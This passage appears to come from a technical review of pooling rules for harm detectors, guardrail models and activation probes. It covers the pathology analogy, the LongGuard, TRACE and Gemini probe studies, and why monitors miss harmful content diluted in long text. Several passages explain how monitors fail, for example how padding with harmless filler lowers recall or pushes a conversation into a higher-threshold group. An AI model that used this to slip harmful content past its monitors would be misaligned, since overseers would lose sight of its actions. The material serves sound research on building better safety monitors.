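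Vanchhay and colleagues argue that attention maps give their model an advantage that max pooling lacks. However, with a linear final layer, max pooling also has exact contributions:

s = c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + … + c_Km_K + b,

where mₖ is the largest value of entry k among all the patches, cₖ is its weight in the final layer and b is a constant. Each term belongs to the patch that supplied that largest value, and adding up a patch's terms gives its contribution. With 4,608 entries, these contributions could be spread over hundreds of patches, so the resulting map might be accurate but hard to read.

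### How a hospital becomes a shortcut

Hospitals differ in how they stain, cut and scan tissue, and these differences remain in the patch vectors. Vanchhay and colleagues could identify a slide's hospital from its vector 91% of the time by finding the most similar slides, compared with 52% for always guessing the largest hospital.

A model can exploit this information when disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. At one hospital in the gastric study, 49% of the slides showed cancer, compared with 31% at the largest. A model that recognised only the hospital, and always gave slides from the first a higher score, would have an AUC of

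1/2 + (p − q)/2,

where p is the fraction of all cancerous slides that come from the first hospital and q is the fraction of all healthy slides that do. For these two hospitals, p is 0.29 and q is 0.16, which gives an AUC of 0.57. At either hospital alone, the model's AUC would be 0.50. Leaving out a hospital exposes such a shortcut because all the test slides come from the same place.

Vanchhay and colleagues reduced the hospital signal by subtracting each hospital's average patch vector, μ, from every patch vector x:

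x′ = x − μ.

The hospital was then identifiable 71% of the time. The average AUC rose by 0.007 to 0.009 for max pooling, ordinary attention pooling and their own model, but not for ACMIL. When they ranked the slides from all hospitals together, no method improved significantly. Stronger corrections removed more of the hospital signal without raising the AUC, which suggests the classifiers were not relying heavily on the remaining signal.

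Even if the correction adds little accuracy, it requires no diagnoses, and ten slides from a new hospital were enough to estimate the average. Using the average from the four training hospitals instead lowered AUC by only 0.002.

Many of the remaining errors had a different cause. Four versions of the model all misclassified the same 555 slides from the largest hospital, about a fifth of that hospital's slides. An examination of individual cells linked false alarms at two hospitals to healthy tissue structured like a tumour, a kind of mistake that removing a scanner's signature cannot correct.

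### Training methods and pretrained pooling

In their nnMIL study, Luo and colleagues also conclude that a more complicated pooling network is not the best way to improve a classifier. Their training method, which samples a fixed number of patches from each slide, improved ordinary attention pooling and DSMIL as well.

Luo and colleagues also tested the models at hospitals that had not supplied training slides. For lymph-node cancer, they trained on slides from two hospitals and tested on 464 slides from five institutions, three of them new. nnMIL did better than the other methods. When predicting survival in four outside groups of patients, it beat the second-best method by 2% to 9%. They did not include max pooling among their seven comparison methods, so their results can't confirm or contradict its success on the stomach slides.

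Sampling patches is risky when the evidence is rare. If a conversation has 200 turns and one threat, a random sample of 50 turns will miss the threat 75% of the time but still carry the label "harmful". Luo and colleagues acknowledge this risk and use all patches at test time. Their method remained competitive at detecting very small tumours, but a tumour can cover several patches while a threat may occupy a single turn.

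In *Do Multiple Instance Learning Models Transfer?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether pooling networks can reuse what they learned on another task, using 11 models pretrained on 21 tasks. Pretrained models consistently did better than models that started from random weights, even when the pretraining task involved a different organ. Pretraining on many kinds of cancer worked especially well, and transferred better than a whole-slide foundation model while using only 6.5% as much training data.

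The transfer results complicate the conclusion from the gastric study. Vanchhay and colleagues compared pooling networks on a single task, and an attention model that had already learned from other tasks might have done better. In *Pretraining Multiple Instance Learning Networks with Multi-Teacher Distillation*, Fu, Li and colleagues observe that developers still typically train pooling networks from scratch on each task, and that the networks often overfit as a result. However, the transfer results concern new tasks and organs, which is a different problem from recognising the same disease at a new hospital.

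### Highlighted passages and platform style

A moderator who reads only the highlighted passages of a long conversation may miss the message that decided the verdict. In the invented conversation with the disclaimer, a tool that displayed only the most heavily weighted message would show "This is only a story", and the moderator might clear the user. It would help to show whether each message raised or lowered the harm score, and to rescore the conversation with the highlighted messages removed one at a time. But if a conversation contains two equally clear threats, removing either one may leave the verdict unchanged, so both could look unimportant.

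Unlike the vector for a separate tissue patch, a language model's vector for one message can contain information from earlier messages. The vector for a harmless "OK" may therefore carry much of the evidence from a threat before it, and removing the threat's vector from the pooling step would leave that evidence in place. To measure the threat's effect, the developer has to delete it from the text and run the language model again.

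A platform's style, including its slang, usual topics and the standard messages it adds to chats, is the equivalent of a hospital's stain. Suppose a developer trains a detector on 10,000 conversations from a gaming platform, 40% of them harmful, and 10,000 from a homework service, 2% of them harmful. A detector that recognised only gaming slang would have an AUC of 0.79 on the combined data, but it could not distinguish harmful conversations from safe ones on either platform alone. Its attention map might highlight the slang, and a moderator could easily accept this as evidence because harmful gaming conversations contain slang too.

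Subtracting each platform's average vector would remove some of this style, but it could also remove part of the signal of harm. If threats are much more common on the gaming platform, its average vector partly reflects those threats. A developer could estimate the averages from conversations that people have judged safe, though this would require labels that the hospital correction does not need.

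## What happens to detection as the text gets longer

As texts get longer, attention pooling misses more harmful ones because of dilution, while max pooling flags more safe ones. Guardrail models that read a whole text at once use attention internally, and in tests most of them miss far more harm in long texts than in short ones. Splitting the text into chunks recovers much of the lost detection but causes more false alarms.

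### How a harmful span loses its weight

Suppose one of a document's n spans is harmful and its raw attention score, or logit, exceeds all the others by a gap g. If the other spans have equal raw scores, softmax gives the harmful span the weight

a = exp(g) / (exp(g) + n − 1).

With a gap of 5, exp(g) is about 148. Now let the evidence of harm be +5 in the harmful span and −3 in every other span, and let the model call a document harmful when the weighted average is above 0:

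s = 5a − 3(1 − a) = 8a − 3.

The score is positive only while a is greater than 3/8. The verdict therefore turns from harmful to safe between 248 and 249 spans, although the harmful span itself has not changed. Solving for the gap shows what a harmful verdict requires at any length:

g > ln(n − 1) + ln(3/5).

| Spans | Weight of the harmful span | Document score | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | +4.5 | 1.7 |
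| 100 | 0.60 | +1.8 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | −2.0 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −2.9 | 8.7 |

Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the required gap. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement for attention inside language models. A network whose raw scores are bounded can't meet this requirement once the text is long enough. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that every item's weight in such a network eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

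If k spans are harmful instead of one, their combined weight is

a = k·exp(g) / (k·exp(g) + n − k),

which depends only on the gap and the harmful share k/n. In this example, the verdict stays harmful at any length as long as the harmful share is above about 0.4%. A document of 1,000 spans would need five harmful ones.

A harmful span can lose weight without changing the verdict. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can cancel the effect if it maps filler to values that contribute nothing to the output. If the harmless spans had evidence of 0 instead of −3, the document score would be 5a, which never falls below 0. But the score would still drop to 0.65 at 1,000 spans and miss a stricter threshold.

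Some researchers have changed the softmax itself. The method in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies the raw scores by s·ln n, where s is an adjustable constant. The weight becomes

a = n^(sg) / (n^(sg) + n − 1),

which approaches 1 in long documents if sg is greater than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which blames fading attention for failed searches across very large document collections, tries this remedy with s starting at 0.43. With that value and a gap of 5, the harmful span's weight at 1,000 spans would be above 0.99 instead of 0.13. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero, so the necessary gap no longer depends on length. Both methods bring attention closer to a maximum. If a harmless span has the highest raw score by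 mistake, it will take nearly all the weight.

### How false alarms accumulate under a maximum

Let p be the probability that a harmless span scores above the threshold. If the spans are independent, max pooling flags a safe document of n spans with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each span has a 0.1% chance of a false positive and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 1% for 10 spans, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. An activation probe that scores every token in a long transcript may have tens of thousands of chances to produce one.

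Correlation between spans makes the false-alarm rate rise more slowly with length. If spans come in groups of ten that always receive the same score, 1,000 spans behave like 100 independent ones, and the false-alarm rate is about 10% instead of 63%. Differences between documents have a similar effect. Suppose 90% of safe documents never trigger the classifier, while the other 10%, perhaps crime novels, trigger it on 1% of their spans. The average false-alarm rate per span is still 0.001, and the rate for documents of 10 spans is still about 1%. At 1,000 spans it reaches only 10%, because the classifier flags nearly all the crime novels and nothing else. A developer therefore can't calculate the false-alarm rate on long documents from the error rate on single spans, and has to measure it on long safe documents.

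In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors that monitor a response while a language model writes it. Their own detector gives each token a risk and combines the risks with noisy-or, so the total never falls as the response continues. Both detectors flag a response if the score crosses the threshold at any token. On one of the two data sets, most of each detector's false alarms came from the longest fifth of safe responses. The pattern on the other data set was less regular.

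### Letting the threshold depend on length

To keep the false-alarm rate for whole documents at a fixed level α, the rate for single spans has to fall as documents grow:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), or approximately α/n.

To keep the false-alarm rate per document at α = 1%, the classifier can wrongly flag one harmless span in 1,000 when documents have 10 spans, but only one in 100,000 when they have 1,000. If harmless scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would have to rise from 3.1 to 4.3 standard deviations above their average. A harmful span 4.0 standard deviations above that average would be caught in the short document and missed in the long one. With max pooling and a controlled false-alarm rate, a harmful span must therefore also stand out more to be detected as the text grows.

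A developer could sort safe conversations into groups by length, find the highest span score in each conversation, and set each group's threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. This accounts for correlation between span scores without modeling it. But it weakens protection against padding, since a user could add harmless messages until the conversation reached a group with a higher threshold.

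A single threshold for all lengths avoids that weakness, but whether its false alarms are tolerable depends on how the flags are used. With p = 0.001, 10,000 harmless spans produce about ten false flags, whether they form 1,000 short conversations or ten long ones. A moderator who reads only the flagged spans has the same amount of work either way. If a flag blocks the entire conversation, the system blocks about 1% of the short conversations and, if spans are independent, 63% of the long ones.

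### Guardrail models on texts of up to 32,768 words

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guardrail models on long texts. Two of the models have a "controversial" category, which was counted once as safe and once as unsafe, making 15 configurations. The benchmark, SafetyNIAH (Safety Needle-in-a-Haystack), places a short labelled passage inside harmless filler. The passages come from 17 existing safety benchmarks and the filler from English Wikipedia. The researchers discarded any filler that at least one of a group of guardrails classified as unsafe. The benchmark contains 30,400 texts of 256 to 32,768 words.

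Average recall, the percentage of harmful texts that the guardrails flagged, fell from 73.1% at the shortest length to 23.0% at the longest. The percentage of safe texts labelled correctly rose from 86.7% to 88.0%. The table gives recall for five of the configurations.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
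| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

WildGuard already missed 86% of harmful texts at 4,096 words, about the length of a long magazine article. At the greatest length, almost 40% of its outputs did not follow the required format and counted as errors. Three other models had the same problem in 6.5% to 36% of cases. An operator could prevent some of these misses by sending texts to a human reviewer when the model's output doesn't follow the format.

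Adding filler makes a text longer and reduces its harmful share. To separate the two effects, Chen, Wu and Hu built a second set in which copies of the harmful passage fill the entire text. Averaged over the 13 models, with the "controversial" category counted as unsafe, recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with filler and from 85.4% to 67.5% with repetition. Greater length without dilution therefore lowered recall by about 18 points, and filler lowered it by another 33. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 18-point drop reflects limits on how much text the models can process and text positions beyond those in their training data. Repetition is an imperfect control, because a text that repeats one threat hundreds of times is itself unusual. Even so, the formula for several harmful spans predicts the large difference, because repetition keeps the harmful share constant.

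Recall also fell when the researchers repeated the test on six of the guardrails with 800 passages and three other kinds of filler. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall fell from 68.7% to 27.3% in real chatbot conversations, from 83.7% to 49.0% in computer code and from 71.7% to 38.7% in Chinese Wikipedia articles. Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the filler was on the same topic as the harmful passage than when it was random. All of these tests used passages inserted into unrelated documents, and harm that belongs to the text around it may be easier or harder to find.

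### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the attention from the last input token, where each of the six guardrails computes its verdict, went to the harmful passage. Averaged over all layers and attention heads (the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights), this share was 3.0 to 5.1 times smaller in the longest texts than in the shortest. The longest texts were 128 times as long, so attention was far from evenly spread, but the filler as a whole received a larger share as the texts grew. When copies of the harmful passage filled the text, the share of attention on them rose.

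The margin by which the models' raw output score for "unsafe" exceeded their score for "safe" shrank along with attention. Attention, this margin and recall remained correlated after the researchers controlled for length, with partial correlations between 0.56 and 0.83.

Two experiments tried to restore detection in texts of 8,192 words or more. Hiding the filler from the model raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. In the other experiment, the researchers took the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favoured the harmful passage and multiplied their attention to it by eight. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads made almost no difference, so lost attention in the selected heads accounts for some of the misses. But this gain was less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler, so filler probably also interferes elsewhere, perhaps by changing the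 vectors that earlier layers compute.

With the harmful passage hidden and an equal amount of filler kept, the guardrails still labelled 24.0% of the texts unsafe. Some of the apparently correct flags on long texts may therefore have little to do with the harmful passage.

### What splitting the text gained and cost

The simplest remedy Chen and colleagues tried is plain chunking, which flags the text if any chunk is unsafe. The table shows averages for the six guardrails, in percent, with F1 measured on harmful texts.

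| Words in text | F1, whole text | F1, 256-word chunks | False alarms, 256-word chunks | False alarms, 64-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 20.8 | 30.8 |
| 4,096 | 59.8 | 79.4 | 27.8 | 44.3 |
| 16,384 | 49.2 | 78.3 | 39.1 | 64.2 |
| 32,768 | 40.2 | 78.1 | 45.4 | 75.5 |

Chunking almost stopped the decline in F1, but it also made the guardrails flag more safe texts. Among the longest texts, they flagged about 16% of the safe ones when they read them whole and 45.4% when they read them in 256-word chunks. These rates are high partly because the safe passages come from safety benchmarks, some of which contain harmless questions that sound dangerous.

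False alarms grew more slowly than they would if chunks were independent. With 64-word chunks, as texts grew from 4 chunks to 16, each extra chunk triggered a flag in about 1% of the safe texts that were still unflagged. Between 256 and 512 chunks, the figure was about 0.15%. The most alarm-prone texts, like the crime novels, are flagged early, so the texts that remain rarely trigger a flag. Averaging six guardrails with different false-alarm rates produces the same pattern, so it's unclear from these figures how much of it comes from the texts. The measured rates may also be too low, because the filler had already passed guardrail screening.

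The full system from Chen and colleagues first runs the guardrail on the whole text and keeps any "unsafe" verdict. If the verdict is "safe", the system checks the text again in chunks, using the chunk size that worked best for texts of that length, or keeps the verdict if chunking had not helped at that length. On held-out SafetyNIAH texts, this raised F1 from 64.9% to 82.0% and the false alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. It processed 1.4 to 2.9 times as many tokens as a single reading. More than half of the benchmark's texts are harmful, which makes the trade-off look better than it would on most platforms. Where one text in a thousand is harmful, a false alarm rate 12.5 percentage points higher would mean about 125 extra false flags for every harmful text.

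The benefit varied greatly between guardrail models. Across five benchmarks, the system raised scores by an average of 40 points for NemotronGuard V3 and 1.8 points for Qwen3Guard, while PolyGuard's fell by 0.1. It also flagged all 320 many-shot jailbreaks, long prompts that give many examples of harmful answers before the real request. The guardrails alone had flagged 73.6% of them. The set contained no safe prompts, so this test could not measure false alarms.

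A second remedy leaves the text whole and sharpens the softmax in selected attention heads, much as Scalable-Softmax does throughout a model. It reached an F1 of 76.4% on SafetyNIAH with a false alarm rate of 21.9%, and it used at most 1.8 times as many tokens. It requires access to the model's internals.

*AprielGuard* (2025), a report on the software company ServiceNow's guardrail model, also tests a detector on chunked text. The detector, Llama Prompt Guard 2, is a small model that looks for attempts to manipulate a language model and can read only 512 tokens at a time. The ServiceNow team gave it overlapping chunks and kept the highest score. Its false-alarm rate for such attacks was 17% on public benchmarks of prompts and conversations, and 71% on records of AI agents at work, which were up to 32,000 tokens long. Chunking can't explain all of these errors, because the rate for Granite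 Guardian 3.2 5B, for which the team describes no chunking, rose from 16% to 90% on the same two collections. The unfamiliar format of the agent records probably caused many of the errors in both models.

### Harmful sentences scattered through a list

Each SafetyNIAH text with filler has its harm in one place, whereas abuse in a forum thread may be spread over many posts. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested harm that is spread out by mixing harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbering them, and asking a language model for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The main experiments used lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral.

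When harmless sentences were added and the number of harmful ones stayed fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they flagged were harmless. They still flagged roughly the right number of sentences. A model like this could be useful for estimating how abusive a thread is even when a moderator could not rely on it to find the abusive sentences.

Raising the harmful share from 5% to 25% improved macro-F1. At 50%, macro-F1 levelled off or fell because the models mistook more harmless sentences for harmful ones, though they kept getting better at detecting the harmful sentences.

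The position of the harmful sentences also affected detection. In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models generally did best when those sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last. In prompts, however, Chen and colleagues found that guardrails caught more harmful passages at either end than in the middle. The difference grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. In chatbot responses, the beginning was the easiest position at every length. In these studies, harm was relatively easy to detect at the start of a text, but the results differed on whether the middle or the end was hardest.

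Implicit harm, which lacks openly abusive words, was harder to detect than explicit harm. Qwen 2.5 detected 86.6% of explicit offensive sentences but only 59.1% of implicit ones, even when given one sentence at a time. Splitting a text into sentences removes the filler, but it doesn't help if the model can't detect the harm in a single sentence.

Checking single sentences gave high recall, between 70.5% and 98.4% depending on the model and type of harm. Precision, the percentage of flagged sentences that were really harmful, was only 28.4% to 58.6%. Harmful sentences were a minority in all three collections, which lowers precision, but the models also made many false alarms. Based on the published figures, Qwen 2.5 flagged about 13% of the harmless comments in the toxicity collection, the lowest rate of the three models. If its errors were independent, flagging every thread that contained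 a flagged comment would flag 93% of harmless threads with 20 comments. Precision was sometimes higher for the shorter lists than for single sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that showing a model many sentences together helps it estimate how many are likely to be harmful.

### Stronger models and training on long texts

The three models in that study date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Newer and larger models still decline, though often by less. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which reasons before it gives a verdict, was the largest model in the SafetyNIAH tests and lost the least recall, 14.8 points. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, lost 48 points and the smaller PolyGuard, with 7 billion, lost 42. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard did less well on ServiceNow's agent records, where it found 46% of the unsafe ones.

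Performance also fell with length in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), where models judge whether each step an AI agent takes is correct, not whether it is harmful. Every model did worse on the longest quarter of the records, by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points on single steps and by 10.8 to 21.7 points on locating the first error. Frontier models generally declined less than small open ones. One version of Gemini held fairly steady when it reasoned before answering but declined sharply when it did not.

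*StepShield* (2026) measures how promptly detectors flag an agent that starts misbehaving. A language model used as a judge scored 0.71 on records of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 on records of 15 to 20. It did slightly better with only the five preceding steps (0.59) than with the entire history (0.55). Twenty steps is a short record for a current agent, so fading attention over thousands of spans can't be the only reason longer records are harder.

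Training on long texts is another possible remedy. ServiceNow trained AprielGuard on examples of up to 32,000 tokens, and the model detected 77% of the unsafe agent records with a false-alarm rate of 2%. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard performed best among the other guardrails with false-alarm rates that low. The same team generated the training data and built the benchmark, which may have favoured AprielGuard.

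In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) examined long-text training more closely with Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. By default, Laya reads at most 512 tokens, including the question. When the decisive passage came after that limit, its accuracy was 26.4%, about the same as guessing, and its average confidence was no lower than when it had read the passage. The task was not harm detection, but this flaw would be serious in a harm detector.

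When the passage was within the part that Laya read, training on long documents instead of short ones raised accuracy by 27.6 points. The filler in that test was office boilerplate, as in the training documents. The gain was 13.2 points with encyclopedia sentences as filler, and there was no gain with texts from Laya's other tasks. A guardrail trained on padded examples might similarly learn to ignore one kind of padding and still fail when a user chooses another.

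## Pooling rules compared on the internal activations of language models

An activation probe can classify an exchange between a user and a chatbot from the vectors that the chatbot's language model has already computed for each token. This takes far less compute than running a second language model. The tokens are the spans, the exchange is the bag, and usually only the exchange has a label, so the probe is a multiple-instance model. Its designers rarely call it one, but they still have to choose a pooling rule.

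Because each token's vector also reflects the text before it, even a rule that uses only the last token could work in principle.

### Six rules on the same activations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compares six pooling rules for probes that detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. Let hᵢ be the vector of token i, w a list of learned weights, and sᵢ = w·hᵢ the token's score. Each rule produces a score s for the conversation, and the probability is σ(s).

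| Probe | Score of the exchange |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Maximum | max(s₁, …, sₙ) |
| Last token | sₙ |
| Rolling mean | the highest average of any T consecutive scores |
| Softmax | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/φ) |
| Attention | a₁(v·h₁) + … + aₙ(v·hₙ), with aᵢ proportional to exp(q·hᵢ) |

In both weighted averages, the weights aᵢ sum to one. The softmax probe approaches the maximum when φ is small and the mean when φ is large, and a token can get a large weight only by having a high score. The attention probe learns separate vectors, q for the weights and v for the evidence, so a token can have a large weight but provide little evidence. McKenzie and colleagues used T = 40 and φ = 5.

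McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, using synthetic prompts and vectors from a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences between them, and the last token did worst. The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens, and only these three rules use them all. The maximum and the rolling mean did almost as well on one dataset of medical dialogues, where particular words may determine the label.

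At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the researchers' best probe found 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model they tested found 55%. The attention probe also made some crude errors. It classified a message about carrying a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". In another prompt, one word had a high stakes score but most of the weight was on harmless words, and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

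No text in these tests was longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the target property was often spread over the whole text. The ranking could be very different when a long document contains only one harmful request.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) shows how much the ranking of pooling rules depends on where the evidence is in the text. It compares last-token, mean and attention pooling on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. For high-stakes conversations, the best mean probe had an AUC of 0.774, the attention probe 0.755, and the two last-token probes 0.687 and 0.686, which agrees with the earlier ranking.

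The ranking reversed for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). The replies in this data follow a template and differ mainly in their final words. A last-token probe did best on claims about arithmetic, with an AUC of 0.879, and the mean probes did worst because they averaged the decisive word with the template around it. The attention probe scored close to the best probes. In one reply, it put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's mistake.

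Formatting tokens can dilute a mean. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens were chat markers that were identical in both classes, so Bajwa and Poesio excluded them from pooling. They did not test max pooling. Their sycophancy result may reflect the template more than sycophancy itself.

### Changing the rule after training

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to detect requests about biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. A mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier in their comparison, which needed about 0.6% as much compute as the protected model. They attribute this to averaging, which dilutes the signal in long prompts.

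Their remedy leaves the training unchanged and replaces the mean only when the probe is in use. The probe gives each token a probability pₜ and keeps a moving average,

eₜ = 0.5pₜ + 0.5eₜ₋₁, with e₀ = 0.

The document score is the highest value that eₜ reaches. A single token with a probability of 1 among zeros raises the score only to 0.5, but four such tokens in a row raise it to 0.94. The score therefore resists isolated errors while keeping most of the maximum's protection against dilution. With this change, the probe's performance was between that of two separate classifiers, which needed about 2% and 9% of the protected model's compute.

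A last-token probe did about equally well once the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. The question encourages the model to gather the relevant evidence at the end. The researchers roughly estimate that it adds about 3% to the model's computation, compared with 0.1% for the moving average.

### Short training prompts and inputs of 900,000 tokens

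*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), includes a far more severe test of length. The researchers trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They list 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks that develop over several turns.

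They then tested the probes on short requests inserted into code from public repositories. The safe versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and a similar process produced the harmful ones. If a harmful request has 90 tokens, it makes up 0.01% of such an input, one-fiftieth of the share that a single threat makes up in a conversation of two hundred turns.

The table gives miss rates and false-alarm rates, in percent, for these long inputs and for multi-turn conversations. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify each text.

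| Detector | Long: misses | Long: false alarms | Multi-turn: misses | Multi-turn: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Maximum applied to an attention-trained probe | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 70.5 |
| MultiMax, trained with the maximum | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Rolling attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
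| Attention trained on long inputs | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

The mean and ordinary attention missed nearly all the long attacks and raised almost no false alarms, which is the pattern expected from dilution. The researchers write instead that attention "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but their results table shows no false alarms for the ordinary attention probe. Their description fits the probe that they trained with attention and then used with a maximum, which flagged 44% of the long safe inputs.

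MultiMax is their name for a rule that takes several maxima and adds them. A small network first turns each token's activations into a vector yᵢ. Each of H heads then scores every token with its own weights vₖ and keeps the highest score:

S = maxᵢ(v₁·yᵢ) + maxᵢ(v₂·yᵢ) + … + maxᵢ(v_H·yᵢ).

Text added at the end cannot lower this score, as with a single maximum. Each head can also take its maximum at a different token, so the rule can combine a request for an address with a later vow.

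MultiMax had far fewer false alarms when the researchers also used the maximum during training. This is probably because training with attention can leave high scores on harmless tokens, as long as those tokens get little weight. The maximum ignores the weights, so one such score can cause a false alarm. Training with the maximum lowers these scores, at least on the kinds of token that occur in short safe prompts. But a 20-head MultiMax probe trained this way still flagged 82% of the long safe inputs.

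Rolling attention limits both errors by taking weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest average. Let vᵢ now be the evidence in token i and αᵢ its attention weight. The average for the window that ends at token t is

(αₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + αₜvₜ) / (αₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ).

Dividing by the weights inside the window removes the effect of tokens outside it. A harmful phrase therefore shares the weight with at most nine other tokens, no matter how long the input is. Averaging over the window also makes one odd token less likely to cause a false alarm.

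Ordinary attention worked about as well when Kramár and colleagues trained it on long inputs, so the weighted average can in principle handle this much dilution. This training cost 22 times as much, because activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, so the system had to keep moving data in and out. If the training inputs were also padded with code, the probe may have learned to ignore code in particular, as Laya did with office boilerplate.

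The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, to search for a better probe. It tried about 2,500 designs and rediscovered MultiMax. Its final design missed 4.8% of the long attacks and flagged 1.7% of the long safe inputs. The researchers trained the probe only on short prompts, but the search used errors on some long inputs to choose among designs. The final design keeps the smallest value of each feature as well as the largest, and its final layer can have negative weights. It could therefore learn to treat some harmless text as evidence that an input is safe, which MultiMax cannot do.

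All the probes used thresholds chosen on short prompts. A lower threshold for long inputs might have caught some of the attacks that attention pooling missed, and a higher one might have removed some of the false alarms from max pooling. AUCs for the long inputs would show how much of each failure came from the threshold, but the results do not include them.

### Multi-turn conversations and error weights

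No pooling rule solved the multi-turn test, in which harmful intent becomes apparent only over several turns. Rolling attention missed 26% of these attacks. Training on long inputs did not help, as 29% were still missed. The two probes that missed the fewest attacks flagged more than 70% of the safe conversations, which also discussed security. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of the attacks but flagged about a fifth of the safe conversations.

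The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so the probes had little chance to learn the pattern. The test set was also small. The published false-alarm rates are all consistent with a set of 61 safe conversations, so the 11.5% rate for rolling attention corresponds to seven false alarms and the 3.3% rate for MultiMax to two.

To rank the detectors, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates on nine test sets into one weighted average:

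E = (w₁e₁ + … + w₉e₉) / (w₁ + … + w₉).

The published error gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to misses, and 2 to false alarms on safe security questions that resemble attacks. The weight on ordinary prompts is high because attacks are rare in real traffic. The error is 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.6% for rolling attention, 3.5% for ordinary attention and 5.4% for trained MultiMax.

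However, the published totals match a weight of 2 for misses, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, ordinary attention would have an error of 7.3% and trained MultiMax 7.0%, which reverses their published order. Changing the weight from 2 to 5 can therefore change whether a detector that misses 88% of long attacks ranks above one that misses almost none.

Random variation in training adds more uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. In simulated repeats of this procedure, rolling attention beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time, so the study gives no reason to prefer either. Rolling attention beat ordinary attention in more than 99% of simulations. The error bars for the best probes overlap with those for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the probes' error bars reflect the random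 starting points, while the language model's reflect the limited number of test examples.

Ordinary attention was among the best designs on twelve public data sets where the training and test texts came from the same source. It did worse when the inputs were much longer than those in training. A developer whose traffic resembles the training data may therefore have no reason to replace ordinary attention.

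### Training a score for every token from one label

A detector that can interrupt a response needs a score after every token, but the label applies to the whole exchange. The simplest solution is to copy the label to every position. If two exchanges share the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful, the opening is labelled harmful in one and safe in the other, so training pushes its predicted probability of harm towards 0.5.

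Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, faced this problem when they trained a language model to monitor Claude's responses. If zₜ is the model's raw score at token t, they could use σ(zₜ) directly or take the cumulative maximum:

pₜ = max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ)).

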